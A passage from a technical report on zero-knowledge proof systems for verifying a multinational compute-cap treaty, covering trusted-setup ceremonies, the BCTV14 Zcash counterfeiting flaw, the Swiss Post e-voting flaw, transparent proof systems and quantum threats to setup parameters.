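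Comparing γ with δ catches only this omission. Suppose one employee had run phase 2 alone, multiplied δ by 2 and kept that multiplier. γ and δ would differ, but the employee could still forge a proof with C = −L/2, which is −10, or 87. The verifier would get 35 + 20 + 2 · 87 = 229, which equals 35 modulo 97. If the only contribution to phase 2 were a random beacon, the multiplier would be public and anyone could forge this way. The snarkjs instructions use an example beacon value that counts from 1 to 31, which a hurried team could copy. So the states should recompute the verifying key from the full transcript of both phases and compare it with the key in their verifier program. They should not trust a key that comes without a transcript, whatever its entries are.

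### When the participants are states

A Zcash user who was not one of the six participants in the 2016 ceremony has to trust that at least one of them was honest and competent. The parties to a compute treaty are few enough that all of them can contribute. A state does not have to trust the others if it generates its own number, destroys it, finds its contribution in the transcript of each phase and derives the verifying key from that transcript. Even if all the other states pooled their numbers, they could not forge a proof that this state would accept. A state that secretly keeps its own number gains nothing unless it also gets all the others.

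This argument depends on the contributing state's own software. Suppose the agreed program, by mistake or by design, draws every private number from only 65,536 possibilities. Since the transcript shows the list before and after each turn, an attacker can try every candidate against each contribution. For 87 contributions that takes under six million attempts, which one computer can do easily. The transcript would still pass every check, because the checks show only that a participant knew a number, not that the number was hard to guess.

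The states can avoid this without agreeing on a program. The checks apply to what a participant publishes, whichever program produced it, so each state can write its own, as Valsorda did. Each state can also generate its own randomness. A hundred throws of a die give about 258 bits, enough for a secret of the size these systems use. A state could mix those throws with numbers from a machine, so that an attacker would have to know both.

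Compromised machines are a harder problem, because the attackers here would be intelligence services. Todd lists some possible attacks, including altering firmware and picking up the radio waves or sounds that a computer gives off while it calculates. He bought his computer with cash in a randomly chosen shop because he assumed nobody could tamper with every computer on sale. That works less well for a government agency that buys through known suppliers. The prover already knows its own number, so it has to steal only one more in a treaty between two states but needs nineteen more in a treaty among twenty, though its allies may hand over theirs.

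A state can protect itself most by contributing more than once. It could make one contribution from a military laboratory, another from a university and a third from a laptop bought that morning, each with different software. An attacker would then have to capture all three numbers in the same phase. The 2017 method makes this practical because each number has to exist only during one turn. The state can then follow Ford's advice and publish its software months ahead for review, while keeping the location and the machines secret.

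A state that joins the treaty later, like a Zcash user, cannot know whether the founders all colluded. It can protect future proofs by adding its own contribution to the setup. With KZG, one contribution is enough. With Groth16, contributing only to phase 2 would not help, because founders who had pooled their phase 1 numbers could still forge proofs. The new state has to contribute to phase 1, and the states then have to repeat phase 2 for every circuit and replace their verifying keys.

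The newcomer has no reason to believe the proofs from earlier quarters, but the other states can prove the same statements again under the new parameters if they have kept their figures and random numbers. They can reuse the commitments they published at the time, provided these do not depend on the setup. Anyone who knows the founders' secret can open an old KZG commitment to false figures, so a new proof about one would be worthless to the newcomer.

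Some states will lack the skills to do any of this. They could hire a company, as Wilcox hired NCC Group, or leave the job to an ally and trust its honesty. A better option would be to use programs from rival states. A small state could make one contribution with an American program and one with a Chinese program, on separate isolated machines, and would be safe as long as at least one program was trustworthy. It could also check the transcript with both programs and stop if either rejected it. It would still need a few people who can keep a computer offline and destroy it afterwards, but that is much easier than writing cryptographic software.

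Under the newer method, a state that refuses to take part cannot block the others, and it loses only the assurance it would have gained by taking part. In the 2016 ceremony, a single participant who walked out could have ruined the event.

### Parameters from the verifying state

States could also do without a ceremony if each verifying state made its own Groth16 parameters and every declaring state tested them before use. The two arrangements differ in the resources they require and in how much assurance a proof gives third parties.

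| | One ceremony for all states | Each verifying state makes its own parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Who could forge a proof | Anyone who has all the private numbers from either phase | Anyone who has that state's secret, and only toward that state |
| Proofs per quarter with 20 states | 20 | 380 |
| Use as evidence before other states | Any state that trusts the ceremony can check the same proof | None |
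| When a state joins later | It contributes, and all states replace their keys | It makes parameters, and the other states test them |

A state that takes part properly in a ceremony is at least as safe as one that makes its own parameters. To forge a proof under parameters the state made alone, an attacker has to steal that state's secret. Under the ceremony's parameters, the attacker has to steal the secret numbers that every participant, including that state, used in a phase. The other contributions therefore still protect the state if its own security fails.

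Separate parameters are still useful for a state that joins after the ceremony. It could issue its own and receive an extra proof from each of the other states every quarter until the next ceremony. A state that suspects its machines were compromised during the last ceremony could do the same. The states could then hold a new ceremony once a year instead of each time a new one joins.

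## How did Zcash's first proof system allow undetectable counterfeiting?

A ceremony protects against forgers who know the setup secret, but for the first two years of Zcash, a person could forge its proofs without that secret. Under the published design of its proof system, the setup produced some curve points that neither the prover nor the verifier needed. Anyone who had those points could turn a valid proof of one statement into a valid proof of another.

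Zcash's first proof system was BCTV14, named for the initials of its authors (Eli Ben-Sasson, Alessandro Chiesa, Eran Tromer and Madars Virza) and the year 2014. It was a faster variant of an earlier SNARK called Pinocchio. Zcash used it from its launch in October 2016 until Groth16 replaced it two years later.

### Moving a proof to another statement

BCTV14 treats each constraint as a left factor times a right factor equals a result. A proof consists of eight curve points. B carries the right factors and C carries the results. The left factors are split between A, which the prover supplies for the witness, and L, which the verifier computes for the public input. A, B and C have different meanings in Groth16. A′, B′ and C′ are copies of A, B and C, each multiplied by its own secret number. The verifier uses K and H in the last two checks.

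| Check | Equation for the numbers inside | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of A | A′ = α·A | The prover built A only from pieces it may use there |
| Copy of B | B′ = α₂·B | The prover built B only from pieces for B |
| Copy of C | C′ = α₃·C | The prover built C only from pieces for C |
| Same values | K = β·(L + A + B + C) | The prover used the same values throughout |
| Circuit | (L + A)·B = H·Z + C | Those values satisfy every constraint |

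The setup fixes the number Z for the circuit. The secrets are α, α₂, α₃, β and a few others that drop out of these equations.

The flaw concerns the check that A′, the copy of A, equals α times A. For each private value, the setup publishes a piece and a copy of that piece multiplied by α. A prover who adds up the pieces in certain proportions to get A can add up the copies in the same proportions to get A′. If the prover puts anything else into A, it cannot work out the matching A′, because it does not know α. The setup also publishes the pieces for the public input, because the verifier uses them to compute L. The only thing that stops a prover from mixing these pieces into A is that they have no published copies multiplied by α.

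BCTV14's setup published those copies too. Electric Coin Company (2019), in its disclosure of the flaw, calls them "bypass elements". *The infinite inflation glitch*, an explainer on the forum of the research group Vac, works through the forgery. The forger starts with a valid proof for the public input x, wants one for the public input y, and changes only two of the eight points:

> new A = A + L(x) − L(y)
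>
> new A′ = A′ + α·L(x) − α·L(y)

The verifier will now compute L(y) instead of L(x), but L(y) plus the new A equals L(x) plus the old A. The last two checks use L and A only as this sum, so they still pass. The checks on B and C use only unchanged values, so they pass too. The check on A passes because the new A′ is α times the new A, and the forger can calculate it from the bypass elements without learning α.

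In the toy arithmetic modulo 97, let α = 5, and let the piece for a single public input be 8, so L is 8 times the input. The bypass element is then 5 × 8 = 40. Suppose the input 3 stands for a true statement and 10 for a false one.

| | Valid proof for input 3 | Forged proof for input 10 |
|---|---|---|
| L, computed by the verifier | 24 | 80 |
| A | 30 | 30 + 24 − 80 = −26, or 71 |
| L + A | 54 | 151, or 54 |
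| A′ | 53 | 53 + (3 − 10)·40 = −227, or 64 |
| 5·A, which A′ must equal | 150, or 53 | 355, or 64 |

Gabizon (2019), in *On the security of the BCTV Pinocchio zk-SNARK variant*, states that an attacker who has a valid proof for some public input can make one for any public input. The attack takes very little work. In *ZKHack I Puzzle*, s3v3ru5 solves a competition puzzle based on the same flaw, using a short loop to turn a proof of 4·1 = 4 into a proof of 4·1 = 1.

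Under a compute treaty, the public input is the cap and the three commitments. A state that used 310, 240 and 860 units could commit to those true figures, then privately make a valid proof for three other commitments to zero. A few multiplications would turn this into a false proof that its 1,410-unit total is under the cap. The state could also start from a proof it received from a rival, since every state uses the same circuit.

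The rivals could not recognize the forgery by examining the file. As in Groth16, random masks make A uniformly random, and it stays uniformly random when a fixed amount is added. A forged proof made from a fresh honest proof therefore has exactly the same distribution as real proofs of true statements.

### How the mistake got in

Pinocchio did not have the flaw. Its verifier computes the public input's share of the left factors, the right factors and the results, and its setup publishes copies only for private values. BCTV14 reduced the verifier's work by having it compute only the left factors' share and leaving the rest to the prover. The prover then needed pieces and copies for the public input in B and C, but still not in A. But the published setup procedure covered every variable in all three lists, perhaps because a single range was simpler to write. An honest prover following the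 paper replaced the unneeded entries with zeros before using the list.

In May 2015, Bryan Parno of Microsoft Research, one of the inventors of Pinocchio, examined the change. *A Note on the Unsoundness of vnTinyRAM's SNARK* points out that the protocol appeared only in a longer technical report, not in the peer-reviewed version of the BCTV14 paper. The report justified the protocol with a lemma stated without proof, which Parno showed was false.

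Parno's example is a circuit that takes three public inputs and returns (c₁·c₂)·(c₁·c₃). The lemma required the polynomials for the public inputs to differ, but a change in one input could still cancel out a change in another. In the example, L depended on c₂ and c₃ only through the sum 3c₂ + 4c₃. Parno made an honest proof that the inputs 1, 2 and 10 give 20. He then sent the same proof with the inputs 1, 10 and 4, for which the right answer is 40. The sum is 46 in both cases, so L did not change, and the verifier accepted 20 as the answer. He confirmed this with libsnark, BCTV14's own implementation of the scheme. He had to turn off one optimization for this example, but found another false statement that passed with the optimization on.

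Parno's attack needs a false public input that gives the same L as a true one. The attack Gabizon found three years later works for any false input, because the forger changes A to offset the difference in L.

The libsnark developers fixed Parno's bug within days by adding one dummy constraint for each public input, plus one more, which made the polynomials independent. This increased the number of constraints in Zcash, then still in development, by 0.00022%. In *A Bug in libsnark* (Wilcox-O'Hearn, Chiesa and colleagues, 2015), Zooko Wilcox welcomed the discovery and argued that having independent scientists search for flaws was the right way to vet such an innovation. The developers also revised the paper that month but left the bypass elements in it. Parno had missed these elements too, although his note prints the two protocols side by side with the changes highlighted, including the longer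 list of copies for A.

Others then built on the paper or reviewed software derived from it. NCC Group's *Zcash Cryptography and Code Review* (2016) found 15 issues before the launch, two of them in libsnark and none critical. The Zcash company's cryptographers tried to write a security proof for BCTV14 in their paper on the 2016 ceremony but did not find the flaw. The ADSNARK design has a similar flaw, as did Fuchsbauer's adaptation of BCTV14, which he corrected after the disclosure.

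Auditors of the software that Zcash users ran had little chance of finding the bypass elements, because the libsnark file format for parameters had no place for them. The ceremony software followed the paper and calculated them, and the transcript that the company published soon after the launch included them. *The infinite inflation glitch* notes that implementations that dropped the unused values, apparently to save storage, were secure against the attack before anyone had thought of it.

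### Eight months of secrecy

Ariel Gabizon, then a cryptographer at Electric Coin Company, found the flaw on 1 March 2018 in Curaçao, the night before he was due to present the 2016 ceremony protocol at a workshop. He asked his colleague Sean Bowe to confirm it, and the two met Wilcox, who told his brother Nathan, the chief technology officer, to delete the transcript from the company's site. As far as the company knows, only these four knew about the flaw until it was repaired. To explain the missing transcript, they falsely said that it had been deleted by accident. Bowe and Wilcox kept an encrypted backup, with one holding the key and the other a USB stick in a safe deposit box. The group later destroyed the backup.

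Gabizon proposed an emergency upgrade with new parameters. Bowe proposed switching to Groth16 as part of Sapling, an upgrade the company was already preparing, so that the change would not raise questions. The group chose Bowe's plan. For NCC Group's *Zcash Overwinter Consensus and Sapling Cryptography Review* (2019), reviewers spent 40 person-days that spring on the new cryptography without knowing that it would also fix a flaw in the old cryptography.

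Sapling activated on 28 October 2018. On 13 November, the company warned Horizen and Komodo, two other cryptocurrencies that used the vulnerable system, and advised them to move to Groth16, but did not explain the flaw. Ben-Sasson, Tromer, Virza and Chiesa learned of the mistake in their own paper only in January 2019. The company disclosed the flaw in full on 5 February.

Hackett (2019), in *Zcash Discloses Vulnerability That Could Have Allowed 'Infinite Counterfeit' Cryptocurrency*, reported that Horizen had finished its repair by 18 January, but that some smaller projects still seemed vulnerable on the day of the disclosure. One was Bitcoin Private, worth about $18 million. Analysts had accused someone involved in that project of secretly creating coins at its launch, and Bowe said there had been no responsible way to tell its team. The company says that Horizen and Komodo together held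 more than two thirds of the capital at risk outside Zcash, and that telling more projects would have raised the risk of a leak for little gain. Snarkjs was also vulnerable because it had copied the scheme from the paper. The original Pinocchio was safe, as was libsnark when it generated its own parameters.

On 18 November 2018, Bowe rebuilt the transcript from the discs that the ceremony participants had kept and posted it, which is hard to reconcile with this caution. Zcash no longer depended on the old parameters, but any project that still did was again exposed to anyone who worked out the flaw. Horizen, one such project, did not fix it until two months later.

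### Did anyone use it?

Electric Coin Company believes that nobody counterfeited Zcash this way, but Hackett reported that the company conceded it could not be absolutely certain. Most of the evidence comes from the company, and some of it is weak.

The company mainly argues that very few people had the skill to find the flaw, and that many experts had missed it. This makes an independent discovery less likely, but one person finding it would have been enough, and that person would have had good reason to stay silent. The company adds that few people had downloaded the transcript. That reduces the number of possible counterfeiters, but the file was public for more than a year, and counterfeiting required only one copy.

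It also searched the blockchain for a "specific kind of footprint" that an attack might have left, which it did not describe, and found none. A forger might have left one by starting from a proof already on the blockchain, since six of its eight points would then appear twice, but could have avoided this by starting from a fresh proof. The public count of coins entering and leaving Zcash's private pool also never showed more coins leaving than had entered. This limits how many counterfeit coins a forger could have taken out, but it would not reveal a forger who took out fewer coins than honest users still had inside.

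Exploitation seems unlikely, mainly because a thief with unlimited free coins would probably have become greedy during those months. That reasoning is weaker for a state forging a compute proof, because the state would gain nothing by forging more than it needed and would not have to withdraw anything from a public pool.

### A perfect ceremony would not have helped

The bypass elements came from the design of the proof system, so the 2016 ceremony would have produced them even if all six participants had been honest and every machine secure. So would a ceremony with 10,000 participants and a random beacon. Anyone checking the transcript would have confirmed that the participants had calculated the elements correctly, as the design required. A state that contributed its own secret number and destroyed it would have gained no protection, because the forger does not need the secret.

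Having each verifying state make its own parameters would also not have been enough. A state that followed the published procedure would have sent the bypass elements to the state whose proofs it wanted to check. A state that used libsnark's built-in generator instead would have been safe, but only by luck.

Running the verifier program could not have exposed the problem either. The program checked its equations correctly, and the verifying key was the same whether or not the setup had published the extra points. A state could test honest proofs for years and recompute the key from the transcript without finding a mismatch.

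Listing every value that the setup published, along with the program that reads it, could have exposed the flaw. Each value should have a known use, but no program read the copies for the public input in BCTV14. Comparing the transcript with the much shorter parameter file that Zcash users downloaded would also have revealed these copies. An unused value is not always dangerous, but the parties running a setup should leave it out unless somebody can show that it is harmless.

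The states could also have refused a scheme without a security proof for the exact list of values it publishes. BCTV14 relied on Pinocchio's proof and the similarity between the two schemes. Gabizon later proved BCTV14 secure with the bypass elements removed, under an idealized model of the elliptic curve and a condition on the circuit's polynomials. A careful attempt to prove the original version secure should have failed at the copies for A. But the company's cryptographers had tried and missed the problem, so the states would need several people to check such a proof independently. Groth16 has had more of this checking, with several independent proofs.

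If a state discovered such a flaw after the treaty had begun, it should disclose the flaw rather than keep it secret as the company did. Zcash processed payments all the time, so announcing the flaw would have invited theft until users had upgraded. Compute proofs are due only once a quarter, so a state could announce the flaw between deadlines, and the others could refuse all proofs under the old system until the parties had agreed on a replacement. The company similarly advised other affected projects to turn off private transactions until the repair was done.

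The proofs from earlier quarters would no longer count as evidence, so each state would have to prove the old statements again, as it would for a newcomer to the treaty. A state that had forged its proofs could not prove them again if its commitments contained the true figures. It might claim to have lost the random numbers it needed, so the treaty should require states to keep them for as long as the parties rely on the proofs.

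## Would a proof system without a trusted setup remove the risk?

A transparent proof system takes its parameters from public randomness, so there is no setup secret for a dishonest ceremony participant to keep. It would not protect a treaty from errors in the circuit or the software. The Zcash flaw that became known in 2026, for example, was in Orchard, a payment pool whose proofs need no trusted setup. Transparent systems also rely on assumptions, some of which researchers have recently undermined.

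### Bulletproofs and Halo 2

Bulletproofs, a proof system from 2017, uses Pedersen commitments. To commit to a figure c, the state publishes c·G + r·H, where r is a random number and G and H are two fixed points on an elliptic curve. This is safe only if the state doesn't know a number n for which G = n·H. Suppose it knew that G = 7·H. A commitment to 860 units with r = 5 is 6,020·H + 5·H, or 6,025·H. A commitment to 390 units with r = 3,295 is also 6,025·H, so the state could commit to the true figure of 860 and later show inspectors 390.

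Programmers avoid this by hashing a public phrase, such as "compute treaty, point 1", and turning the output into a point on the curve. Anyone can repeat the calculation and get the same point. To find the link between two such points, an attacker would have to solve the discrete logarithm problem, which means working out n from n·G.

With one point for each entry, a prover can commit to a long list in a single value. It then shows that it knows the list by folding it. Suppose the list is (3, 4) and its two points hide the numbers 10 and 20, again modulo 97. Without the random mask, the commitment P hides 3·10 + 4·20 = 110, or 13. The prover sends two cross terms, L = 3·20 = 60 and R = 4·10 = 40. The verifier replies with a random number, say 3. The prover folds its list into 3 + 3·4 = 15 and sends that. The verifier folds the points the opposite way, multiplying the second by 1/3, which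 is 65 modulo 97. This gives 10 + 65·20 = 1,310, or 49. The verifier then checks:

> 15 · 49 = P + 65·L + 3·R

Both sides equal 56. A prover without a list that fits P would have had to choose L and R without knowing that the verifier would send 3.

Each round halves the list, so a million entries take 20 rounds and add only 40 points to the proof. The full protocol folds two lists at once and proves the sum of the products of their matching entries, and any circuit's constraints can take that form. But the verifier has to fold all the points itself, so checking takes longer as the circuit grows.

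Bulletproofs suit the compute cap well. Anyone can subtract the three published commitments from 1,000·G to get a commitment to the state's unused allowance, here 60 units. The state then proves that the three figures and the unused allowance all lie between 0 and 65,535. If the state had used 1,410 units, the unused allowance would be −410, which in modular arithmetic becomes a very large number outside the range. One proof of 672 bytes covers all four values.

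Halo 2, which Zcash uses for Orchard, works with polynomials as PLONK does. It commits to a polynomial's coefficients as a list and opens the commitment by folding, instead of using KZG commitments.

In both systems, the prover must fix L and R before learning the verifier's random number. To make a proof that fits in one file, the prover computes that number itself by hashing all its messages so far, a method called the Fiat–Shamir transform. Groth16 doesn't need it because its test point is hidden in the parameters. A transparent system therefore requires trust in a hash function instead of trust that a secret was destroyed.

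### STARKs

STARKs use no elliptic curves. The prover writes the witness and the intermediate values of the calculation in columns and treats each column as the values of a polynomial. It evaluates each polynomial at, say, four times as many points and hashes the results in pairs until one hash is left. This hash, the root of a Merkle tree, commits the prover to the whole table. The prover can later reveal any entry, along with the few hashes that link it to the root.

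The proof system turns the constraints into a division of polynomials, much as in a KZG opening. The resulting values fit a low-degree polynomial if and only if the witness satisfies every constraint. The verifier therefore has to test for low degree, usually with FRI, which also works by folding.

Let f(X) = 3 + 2X + 5X² + X³. With Y = X², the even terms are 3 + 5Y and the odd terms are X(2 + Y). The verifier sends a random number, say 4, and the prover commits to the folded polynomial (3 + 5Y) + 4(2 + Y) = 11 + 9Y. The verifier then asks for f(10) and f(−10), which are 1,523 and −517. Half their sum is 503, and their difference divided by 20 is 102. At Y = 100, the folded polynomial must equal 503 + 4·102 = 911, and it does, since 11 + 9·100 = 911.

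Each fold halves the degree, so after 20 folds a polynomial with a million terms becomes a constant. A cheating prover has to put wrong entries somewhere in its tables, and the verifier catches it only if a spot check lands on one. These spot checks also reveal some entries, so a STARK hides the witness only if the prover adds random masks. Many blockchain projects use STARKs just to save computation and leave the masks out, so a treaty would have to require them.

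### What the systems cost

The table compares four systems for a version of the cap statement in which the three commitments use SHA-256, a standard hash function. This version takes roughly 100,000 constraints. The times are order-of-magnitude estimates for one ordinary computer and depend heavily on the software.

| System | Proof size | Proving time | Verification time | Main assumptions | Resists quantum computers? |
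|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groth16 | 192 bytes | Seconds | Milliseconds, whatever the circuit | Destroyed setup secret, pairing-friendly curves | No |
| Bulletproofs | About 1.5 kilobytes | Up to a minute | About a second, more for larger circuits | Discrete logarithms, Fiat–Shamir | No |
| Halo 2 | 5 to 10 kilobytes | Seconds | Tens of milliseconds, more for larger circuits | Discrete logarithms, Fiat–Shamir | No |
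| STARK | 50 to 500 kilobytes | Seconds | Tens of milliseconds | Hash function, low-degree test, Fiat–Shamir | Probably |

Groth16 has the smallest proofs and the fastest checks. This matters on a blockchain, where thousands of computers store and check every proof.

### Swiss Post's commitment parameters

Careless code can introduce a setup secret into a system designed to have none. In 2019, Swiss Post was testing an e-voting system written by the company Scytl. Several servers in turn shuffled and re-encrypted the votes so that nobody could link a vote to a voter. Each server had to prove that it had only shuffled and re-encrypted the votes, using a proof by Bayer and Groth that relies on Pedersen commitments to lists.

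*Ceci n'est pas une preuve* (Lewis, Pereira and Teague, 2019) showed that each server generated its own commitment points and could cheat with them. The function that was supposed to return a random point picked a random number and multiplied a standard point by it. Those numbers link the points, like the 7 in the example above. A server operator who saved them could open the commitments to anything. The points looked perfectly random, so no audit of a finished proof could reveal whether anyone had cheated this way.

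The researchers built two forgeries. One lets the first server swap votes if it knows the random numbers that voters' computers used to encrypt them, for example because malware leaked them. In a transcript that Lewis and colleagues published, the votes (2, 2, 3, 7) become (2, 3, 3, 7), so candidate 3 wins instead of candidate 2, and the proof still passes. The other forgery needs no leak, because the last server can decrypt the votes anyway. If voters may choose several candidates and one candidate's code happens to equal a certain encryption parameter, the server can add a vote for that candidate to every ballot.

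Scytl had a formal security proof for the system, but the proof assumed that the shuffle was sound and did not model how the points were generated. Lewis and colleagues saw no sign that anyone had planted the flaw, but noted that a saboteur would also have chosen one that could pass for an accident.

On 12 March 2019, the Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Release of source code leads to discovery of flaw* (2019) stated that the system did not meet the legal requirements for electronic voting. The Chancellery told Swiss Post to improve its security processes and promised to review the certification procedure. Researchers had found the flaw by reading the code, which Swiss law required Swiss Post to publish.

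Swiss Post said in *Error in the source code discovered and rectified* that the error had been known since 2017 and that Scytl had not fully corrected it. Scytl (2019) called this a misinterpretation. Swiss Post also stressed that an attacker would have needed control of its secured computers and help from several insiders. This is not very reassuring, because the proofs were meant to protect voters from insiders. In a treaty, the prover is the suspect and already controls its own computers.

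No canton had used the new system in a real vote. But researchers soon found another flaw, this time in the part that lets voters check that their vote was registered correctly. Four cantons were already using that part. Swiss Post withdrew its system from the 19 May vote, according to the Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Federal Chancellery to review e-voting* (2019).

The remedy for the commitment points is to derive them by hashing an agreed phrase and have every verifier repeat the derivation. Lewis and colleagues add that the numbers defining the group must be derived and checked the same way. Treaty parties can run these checks in seconds. This gives transparent systems an advantage over Groth16, because no test can confirm that someone destroyed a setup secret.

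The states would also have to check the last step of the proving software. STARKs are large, so many projects wrap them in a short Groth16 proof that a valid STARK exists, which brings back the setup secret. For example, in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, a 2026 paper led by Google's quantum computing group, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues used SP1, a tool that proves the execution of ordinary programs, with Groth16 on top to prove that they had an efficient attack on elliptic curves without publishing it.

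### How many spot checks does a STARK need?

The safety of a STARK depends on how many wrong entries a cheating prover must put in its table. If at least half the entries have to be wrong, each spot check has at most a one-half chance of missing them, and the chance that 128 checks all miss is at most 2^-128. Cryptographers call this 128 bits of security.

The tables of low-degree polynomials form a Reed–Solomon code. To save work, the verifier combines the columns of the prover's table using random multipliers and tests the combination instead of each column. This is safe only if a bad column almost always makes the combination bad too, a property known as a proximity gap. FRI "relies crucially" on this property, according to *Optimal Proximity Gap for Folded Reed–Solomon Codes via Subspace Designs* (2026).

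How much the verifier can conclude depends on how far the proximity gap extends. For a table four times longer than necessary, the numbers are:

| Share of wrong entries covered | Chance that one check misses | Checks for 128 bits | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 37.5% | 62.5% | 189 | Proven |
| Up to 50%, the Johnson radius | 50% | 128 | Proven |
| Up to 75%, the capacity of the code | 25% | 64 | Conjecture, false close to the limit |

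Many projects chose their number of checks by the proximity gaps conjecture, which halves the proof size compared with the best proven bound. In 2025, several papers showed that the conjecture cannot hold in full generality. *A Syndrome–Space Approach to Proximity Gaps and Correlated Agreement* (2026) summarizes them as showing that claims up to capacity fail in certain regimes and need careful wording. In *Proximity Gaps Conjecture Fails Near Capacity over Prime Fields*, Kambiré (2026) then proved that the gap fails slightly below capacity for one family of codes. The distance below capacity at which it fails shrinks in proportion to 1 over the logarithm of the table's length.

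These results removed the justification for the most optimistic security claims, but they did not produce forged proofs for working systems. If the conjecture failed within 0.05 of capacity, each check would miss with a probability of 30% instead of 25%, and a system with 64 checks could claim 111 bits instead of 128. Proven results alone support a claim of 64 bits. The true figure is probably in between. The question is still open, and *Locality of Curve-Decoding and Improved Proximity Gaps* (2026) cites a "Proximity Prize" challenge devoted to it.

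The combination step also introduces an error. The classical bound on this error is n/q, where n is the length of the table and q is the number of values that the random multipliers can take. With n = 2^24 and q = 2^128, this limits security to 104 bits, however many checks the verifier makes. *Affine Combiners for Reed-Solomon Proximity Gaps* (2026) proposes another way of combining columns that reduces the error to about 1/q, which would recover the 24 lost bits. A treaty could also use a larger q and accept slower proving.

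### A hash in place of the verifier

With the Fiat–Shamir transform, a dishonest prover can retry in private. If the hash function returns spot checks that would expose the cheating, the prover changes one of its random masks and hashes again, sending nothing until an attempt succeeds. Against a system with 64 bits of security, this takes about 2^64 attempts.

A state with large data centers could do that. The treaty's cap of 1,000 units is 10^27 operations, or about 2^90. If each attempt took 1,000 operations, a state could make 2^80 attempts in a quarter without breaking the cap. Defeating 64 bits of security would take only about a fiftieth of one unit. A security level that is enough to protect a payment is therefore too low here, and the parties should insist on at least 128 bits under proven bounds.

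Retrying assumes that the hash function behaves like a source of random numbers. The security proofs for Fiat–Shamir make the same assumption, known as the random oracle model. But a real hash function is a short program, and a circuit can contain that program. Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov used this to attack a proof system built on GKR, a well-known method for proving calculations that run in layers (*How to Prove False Statements*, 2025). Their circuit calculates in advance the challenge that the hash function will return, then uses it to make a false result pass. Earlier examples of such failures involved protocols that nobody would use in practice.

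They also showed that for any circuit, an attacker can build a second one that gives the same output for every input but lets the attacker prove a false output. Testing therefore could not reveal a rigged circuit, so the parties would have to read it.

In *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, on his blog Schneier on Security, the security expert Bruce Schneier calls the paper exciting in theory but does not expect it to lead to real-world attacks, because the circuits are still highly contrived. He is probably right about a circuit that adds three numbers, since reviewers can read every constraint and the circuit does not need to calculate the proof's own challenges. The risk is greater for a system that proves the execution of arbitrary programs, like the one Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose for AI training, because a long program gives a hostile author more places to hide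 such a calculation. As a precaution, the parties can generate the challenges with a hash function that the circuit does not use for anything else. Programmers can also mistakenly leave messages out of the hash, but that is an error in the code, not in the Fiat-Shamir transform.

### Recovering a setup secret with a quantum computer

A large quantum computer could solve the discrete logarithm problem with Shor's algorithm. In what Babbush and colleagues call an "on-setup attack", the attacker uses this to compute τ from two published parameters, such as G and τ·G in a KZG setup. The attacker has to do this only once, and anyone who then receives τ can forge proofs on an ordinary computer.

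Even a perfect ceremony gives no protection against an attacker who can compute discrete logarithms. If ten thousand participants all destroyed their private numbers, the attacker could still recover the product of those numbers from the published points, which is all the attack requires. One logarithm is also enough to forge a Groth16 proof. The attacker computes the ratio of γ to δ from their two points in the verifying key, copies α and β into the proof as A and B, and sets C to −L times that ratio.

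Transparent proof systems that use elliptic curves have the same weakness, since a quantum computer could also find the discrete logarithm between two hashed points. Babbush and colleagues list Bulletproofs as exposed to on-setup attacks but say that Orchard eliminated this vulnerability with Halo 2, although they expect quantum computers to break Orchard's proofs in other ways. This distinction is hard to defend because Halo 2 also commits to polynomials with fixed points, so a forger who had the discrete logarithm between two of them could repeatedly open commitments to different values. The parties should treat both Bulletproofs and Halo 2 as exposed to on-setup attacks.

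Babbush and colleagues estimate that a quantum computer with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits (its basic units) could take about 20 minutes to break a 256-bit curve of the kind Bitcoin uses. They expect the larger curve in Zcash's Groth16 system to need a somewhat bigger machine. Google's best processor has 105 qubits, according to Physics World's *New findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers*.

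Most discussion of quantum attacks concerns attackers who have to steal a payment within minutes. Someone attacking a treaty's parameters has years, so slower and smaller machines matter more. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) estimates that 26,000 neutral-atom qubits could break a 256-bit curve in a few days. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) cites an estimate of 26 days for 20,000 trapped ions. *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (Guang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attacker can also split the work into 102 shorter runs. Each is about a quarter as demanding as one full run, but the total work rises almost ninefold, which a patient state might well accept.

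Forecasts of when such machines will exist vary a lot:

| Source | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Mosca and Piani (2025), in *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025* | 28–49% within 10 years and 51–70% within 15, from a survey of 26 experts |
| Project Eleven (2026), a company that sells protection against quantum attacks | 2033, with a range from 2030 to 2042 |
| Quantum Computing Report's *Q-Day accelerated timeline across wider attack surface* | Most likely 2032 for attacks that can run offline |

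The expert survey is the least commercial of these, since the others come from firms that benefit from alarm, but it predates the 2026 papers that lowered the estimated number of qubits needed. Still, organizations with a lot to lose are acting on early dates. The internet company Cloudflare (2026) aims to replace vulnerable cryptography by 2029, and new purchases for US national security systems face a deadline of 1 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *NSA Warns Future Quantum Computers Could Break Widely Used Public-Key Cryptography* (2026).

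The parties to a treaty cannot count on a public warning that quantum computers can break codes. Babbush and colleagues expect research to become less open as the machines get closer to that point, and think the first sign might be a theft on a blockchain. A state that built such a machine for espionage could use it for a few days to attack the treaty's parameters, then forge proofs that look exactly like honest ones.

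A quantum computer would mostly undermine later proofs and inspections. A proof that the other states received and stored before anyone had such a machine would still be good evidence, and Pedersen commitments would still hide the figures. But a state with a quantum computer could open its old Pedersen commitments to false figures when inspectors came to check them. Hash-based commitments do not have this problem.

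### Choosing a system for a compute cap

Twenty states that each make one proof per quarter produce 80 proofs a year. If each proof were a 500-kilobyte STARK, ten years of proofs would take up 400 megabytes, and one laptop could check them all in minutes. Groth16's small proofs and fast checks justify its trusted setup on a blockchain, but they offer almost no benefit here.

The states could use the savings to improve safety, with 189 spot checks instead of 64, a larger q, and a conservative hash function such as SHA-256 instead of the newer ones designed to reduce the computation needed for proving. They would need no ceremony when the circuit changed or a new state joined. A small state could check the parameters without keeping a computer offline and destroying it.

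Proving time is the one drawback that could still matter if a proof had to cover training steps and not just a sum. But Groth16 has no advantage there, since its prover must also do heavy curve arithmetic for every constraint.

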